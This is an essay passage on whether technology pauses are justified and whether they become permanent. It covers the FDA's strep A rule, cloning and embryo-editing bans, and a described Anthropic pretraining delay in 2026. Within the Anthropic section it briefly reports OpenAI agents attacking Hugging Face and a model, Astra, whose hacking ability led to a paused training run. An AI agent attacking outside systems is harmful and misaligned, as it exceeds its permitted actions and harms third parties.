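Group A streptococcus, or strep A, may give critics of caution a much more serious case. The bacterium usually causes nothing worse than a sore throat, but in some children repeated infections lead to rheumatic fever, which can damage the heart and kill them years later. Grace lists strep A vaccines among the valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution. She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, while 500,000 people a year died of the disease.

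Her dates are roughly right, but the ban was more limited than that. In the 1960s researchers gave an experimental strep A vaccine to 21 children whose brothers or sisters had had rheumatic fever, and three of the children later developed it. The study was too small to prove that the vaccine was to blame, but it alarmed people. In 1979 the FDA prohibited strep A material in a class of bacterial vaccines then on the market, and developers treated the rule as a barrier to new vaccines as well. The FDA revoked the rule in December 2005, calling it obsolete and a perceived impediment to vaccine development. By then a modern trial had already taken place. It began recruiting adults near Baltimore in 1999, so the effective gap was closer to 20 years than 30.

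The death toll is also reasonable, but it applies to a particular time. A widely cited 2005 review estimated that severe strep A disease killed at least 517,000 people a year, including about 233,000 from rheumatic heart disease and 163,000 from invasive infections, in which the bacteria reach the blood or deep tissue. The data were poor in many of the worst-affected countries, and the review did not estimate deaths for every year since 1979.

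By 2025, 26 years after the modern trials started, there was still no licensed strep A vaccine. At that pace, a programme that started in 1979 wouldn't have produced one by 2005. On this reckoning, nobody who died of strep A while the rule was in force died because of it. Multiplying 500,000 annual deaths by 26 years to blame the FDA for 13 million deaths assumes that an effective vaccine would have been available to everyone on the day the ban began.

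Any victims of the ban would be the people who die between the date a vaccine would have arrived without it and the date one does arrive. Suppose a vaccine would reach half of those at risk and prevent 60% of deaths among them. With 500,000 deaths a year, it would save 150,000 people annually, so a ban that delayed it by ten years would lead to 1.5 million more deaths, and a one-year delay would lead to 150,000.

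The FDA's rule may have delayed a strep A vaccine by anywhere from zero to about 20 years, because there were other obstacles. Strep A has more than 200 strains, researchers feared that a vaccine would cause the same damage as the disease, and companies had little reason to spend heavily on patients who mostly couldn't pay. Some modern vaccine designs also rely on genetic techniques that were primitive in 1979. The rule didn't apply outside the United States, yet no other country produced a vaccine.

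Even so, this is the best example in this section of caution that may have killed people. The rule stayed in force for decades after its purpose had disappeared, and the people with most to lose lived in countries that had no say in American drug policy. The FDA's original decision, which followed three sick children, was a smaller mistake than its failure to reconsider it. But penicillin prevents most rheumatic fever if doctors treat the sore throat in time, so governments could have saved many of the same people without a vaccine.

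### Whether pauses become permanent

A halt can outlast its purpose if its rules are forgotten. Matthew Barnett, the critic who calculated how many people would die during a ten-year pause, worries that an AI pause would also last much longer than its supporters intend. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that laws would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade, with no fixed end date, though he allows that such a ban might not last forever.

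He thinks a pause could last because developers may never be able to prove that a new model is safe. People might also extend it for fear that AI's abilities would jump suddenly when it ended. He contrasts halts that ended quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA research, with bans on human cloning and inherited gene editing that nobody seems likely to lift.

Cloning fits his argument fairly well. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Within days, President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories not to attempt it. Clinton's bioethics commission wanted Congress to ban cloning babies under a law that would expire after three to five years unless renewed. Congress never passed such a law, but many other countries banned the practice with no end date. Almost 30 years later, nobody has credibly shown that they have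 cloned a baby.

These bans also block the human experiments that could best show whether cloning is safe, so evidence for lifting them can come only from animal studies. A pause on larger AI models would be less likely to prolong itself in this way if researchers could keep studying existing models.

Inherited gene editing is a harder case because more people might want it. Editing an embryo changes the DNA that the child will pass on to their own children. At a summit in 2015, scientists said it would be irresponsible to do this until the safety problems were solved and society broadly agreed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it anyway, producing twin girls with edited genes. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 a group of scientists including Paul Berg called for a worldwide moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each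 country could decide for itself.

An expiry date may not stop a pause from becoming permanent. Since December 2015 the US Congress has barred the FDA from considering trials of edited embryos, in a clause that lapses unless Congress renews it each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out, but the full committee soon put it back. Renewal became routine because few voters or companies pressed for the ban to end.

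Grace thinks that delay is "probably finite by default" and finds the idea that halted AI research would never restart too wild to answer in detail. The obvious argument for her view is that somebody will resume work on a technology if it is valuable enough. Gene editing offers some support. Doctors now treat sickle-cell disease by editing patients' own blood cells, a change their children don't inherit, and by 2025 investors were funding American start-ups that hoped to edit embryos.

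But Grace's own list of restrained technologies includes human cloning and genetic manipulation, which she calls economically valuable and barely pursued in any country. She also notes that social disapproval and regulation often slow a technology by much more than a year or two. So Grace may be right that a pause would end, and Barnett right that it could last for decades, which would be little better than a permanent pause for someone who is ill now.

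Some halts probably last largely because people lose little by them. Parents who carry a serious genetic disease can usually have embryos screened instead of edited. Researchers who wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells found in 2006 that they could make similar cells from skin. The bans on editing and cloning embryos survive partly because people have these alternatives. Nuclear testing, another of Barnett's examples, fits the same pattern. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped all tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed them in 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. The 1963 treaty has lasted much longer, probably because it allowed governments to keep testing underground.

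Germany is a better example for Barnett, because nuclear power was plainly valuable. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered the oldest reactors shut for three months, but they never restarted. Parliament then voted to close the rest, and the last three shut in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the extra pollution, mainly from coal, was killing about 1,100 people a year. However, Germany had planned to give up nuclear power before the accident, and other countries kept building reactors. Germany shows that one country can permanently give up a valuable technology, but none of these cases shows the whole world doing so.

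If advanced AI can do even a fraction of what Amodei expects, it would be more tempting to restart than any of these technologies. A permanent worldwide pause would therefore need much stronger enforcement than the bans on cloning, which hardly anyone wants to break. Barnett believes it could require something close to a global police state. If he is right, that is also a reason to doubt that the pause would last. A long pause in one country, or in a few cautious ones, is much easier to imagine.

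### How much the old cases can show

A handful of halts is too few to estimate how likely an AI pause would be to succeed or become permanent. The cases also weren't chosen at random. Grace collected examples to show that restraint is common, while Barnett looked for bans that persisted. Technologies that researchers quietly abandoned are easy to overlook because they left no products and few records.

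Hindsight makes it hard to judge the decisions fairly. The scientists of 1974 look too cautious because no recombinant bacterium caused an epidemic. If one had, Asilomar would be famous for letting the work restart too soon. The losses are also hard to see, because nobody can name the people a drug would have saved if it had been developed.

Most of these halts also left other places free to continue, so researchers can make comparisons like the one between Italy and France. A worldwide pause would rule out such comparisons. Biologists used the gene-splicing halt to design safer experiments, so a reader of Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, goes too far in arguing that people can't learn while they are paused. But the biologists did need to restart to find out that most of the dangers were imaginary.

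Money is perhaps the largest difference. In July 1974 no company was selling anything made with recombinant DNA, and the scientists who stopped risked losing little more than credit for making a discovery first. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic had a stock market value of around $1.3 trillion when it announced its own delay.

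### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company wanted more time to protect the model from theft and make sure it would behave as intended. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if safety work hasn't progressed far enough by January. The company has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. It will not use any new frontier model for research into making AI more capable during the 14 days after training it.

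OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was forced to pause training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) describes OpenAI halting its biggest training run for a few weeks because a new model, Astra, was so good at hacking. Outside testers then said they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez argues that no company wants to pause first because it can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals every week it waits.

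Anthropic made this decision by itself, and the company and its shareholders bear most of the direct cost. Amodei says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Customers will wait longer for a better model, but they keep the ones they have, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9. People hoping for medical advances, whom nobody consulted, might also wait slightly longer.

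Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to what the delay cost. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post from Tech Trenches, notes that the company was joining major share indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. Investors had also had a month to react, because the documents for Anthropic's October share sale had mentioned a delay of more than a month.

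Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gave up. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see training begin. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some other models and was now using its computers for later stages of their training. Another replied that someone inside would probably speak out if the pause were fake. False statements to investors also carry legal risks, so the company probably did delay something. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic might be able to confirm the details.

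The six-week training delay probably does little to slow AI as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose model finds that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

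The delay also deprives people of very little. On Bostrom's assumptions, with a 20% starting risk of catastrophe and the world's actual death rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it cuts that risk by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. A delay of two or three days needs to cut it by only about 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 25,000. Six weeks of work on security and alignment might plausibly achieve that, though nobody can measure a change so small.

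The 14-day wait may matter more, though it sounds less impressive. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from every frontier company. Under the group's model, that would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland supports this as a first step, but wants a pause on AI research itself, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

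One commenter on StanislavKrym's post explained why a company like Anthropic might slow down but refuse to stop. If it thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. The reasoning is sound if those numbers are right, but every company has an incentive to believe it is the careful one. Anthropic will decide in January whether research on its own model can restart, whereas the Cambridge residents who made that decision about research in their city had no stake in its success.
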